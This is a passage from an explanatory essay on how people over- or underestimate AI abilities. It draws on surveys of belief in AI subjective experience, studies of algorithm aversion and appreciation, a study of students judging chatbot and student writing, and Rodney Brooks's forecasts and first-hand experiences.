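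In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel. The median researcher gave a 1 percent chance that some AI system already had it, and the median member of the public gave 5 percent. For 2034, the medians were 25 percent for researchers and 30 percent for the public. The public was more inclined to think that AI would never have it (25 percent against 10). One version of the survey asked for the year by which the chance would reach a given level and did not allow the answer "never", which may have made the dates too early.

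These answers cannot show an attribution error, because nobody has measured an actual rate to compare them with. But another result suggests how beliefs about minds could lower expectations of ability. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Most researchers did not think this about any of the jobs on the list. Someone who believes that judges need feelings and that programs have none will expect a program to be a bad judge without checking its verdicts.

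### After the first mistake

People may also give up on a program too quickly. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and then choose whether to bet on a statistical model or a human forecaster. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not. This held even when they had seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

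A user can start with a high opinion of a program and still end up expecting too little of it. Suppose a user thinks a program is 90 percent likely to be sound and 10 percent likely to be broken, and that a sound program gets 99 percent of answers right while a broken one gets 30 percent right. The user expects a success rate of about 92 percent. A sound program rarely makes mistakes, so after seeing just one, the user should conclude that the program is 89 percent likely to be broken and expect a success rate of 38 percent. If the true rate is 85 percent, the user has gone from overestimating it by 7 percentage points to underestimating it by 47. The user reasoned correctly but had not considered that the program might be fairly good, rather than nearly perfect or broken.

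Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They had people estimate things such as the weight of a person in a photograph, showed them advice, and let them revise their estimates. They measured the influence of the advice as follows:

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

People gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Weight here means how far someone moves from their first guess toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. For example, someone who guesses 70 kilograms, hears 80 and changes the guess to 74 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. The exception was a group of professional forecasters, who gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did and made less accurate estimates as a result.

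The two studies are compatible, because the participants in Logg and her colleagues' study had not watched the algorithm fail. People seem to trust an algorithm until they see it make a mistake. This helps explain why some people turned down the parenting chatbot Dewey after seeing its stranger mistakes.

### Two essays by one student

Prior opinions of AI may influence how people judge its work in either direction. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, showed students at a Chinese university two passages on why Chinese children lack critical thinking. Both came from drafts of the same student's paper. One, written by a Baidu chatbot, was clearly organised but cited research that did not exist. The other, written by the student, was lively but short on logic.

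The passages were unlabeled, but about nine in ten students in the first part of the study could tell which one the chatbot wrote. Just over half rated the reasoning in the student's passage higher, about a quarter rated the chatbot's higher, and the rest rated them equally. Students tended to see only strengths in the passage they preferred and only weaknesses in the other. Some who preferred the chatbot's passage mistook its invented research for real evidence, while some who preferred the student's passage mistook its smooth style for logic.

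The researchers concluded that people's marks reflected their existing beliefs about AI's reasoning. That is plausible, but the students gave their opinions of AI after marking the passages, so a poor passage may have lowered their opinion. A second part, with 204 usable answers, does not resolve this. Its questionnaire mixed praise ("clear logical structure") with criticism ("lacks depth"), and the researchers do not say whether they reversed the scores for the critical items. As printed, the average score for AI's logic was higher among students who preferred the human passage. If a high score means a good opinion, this contradicts the conclusion. There was also only one passage of each kind, so the students who gave the chatbot's passage low marks may have judged it correctly.

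### What raises expectations and what lowers them

Recent forecasts have tended to be too low for mathematics and coding, where a computer can often check the answer, and too high for robots in homes, where every staircase is different. Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, expects the hands of deployed humanoid robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. AI's effects on the economy are even harder to forecast. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' disagreement about these effects comes mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI will improve.

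Using a system first-hand should make people less likely to expect too much or too little of it, but only if they see a fair sample of what it does. Brooks took two dozen rides with Waymo in 2025. He also once had to walk straight at an empty Waymo three times to stop it squeezing past a lorry with a pallet sticking out. Someone who had only enjoyed the rides would probably have expected more of the car than someone who had only seen it at the lorry.

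First-hand experience also goes out of date. When Brooks first used ChatGPT, for a programming job, it recommended functions that did not exist. Brooks now says that coding assistants have made "real progress", but someone who gave up after such an answer would have had no reason to find out. People who use only a free chatbot may also be judging AI by a weaker model than the best one on sale. The best score for fixing bugs rose from 55 to 71.7 percent around the time of the survey of 421 forecasters, and some of those who forecast slow progress seem to have started from the older figure. Researchers could measure how common outdated experience is by asking people which model they last used, and when, before asking what AI can do.

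A small error about the rate of progress grows into a large one over time. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months and a forecaster thinks it doubles every six, the forecast will be too low by a factor of two after one year and eight after three. Science fiction writers have made this kind of mistake too. Brooks points out that the computer in the original *Star Trek*, set about three centuries in the future, looked laughable within 30 years, and that in later series the crew still carried large files around the ship by hand. The error can also grow in the other direction, as it has with robots, because each year without a working demonstration makes the old hopes for them look more excessive.

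People with a stake in the answer may be biased in either direction. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them at forecasting, saying that the full report told "a very different story". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and it argues that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters working with AI. Brooks, who says the promises about humanoid robots are not plausible, founded a company that makes non-humanoid warehouse robots. The head of a humanoid robot company, who has at least as much at stake, has said that such robots will be in 10 percent of American households by 2030. These interests don't show who is right, but the prediction about household robots can be checked in 2030.
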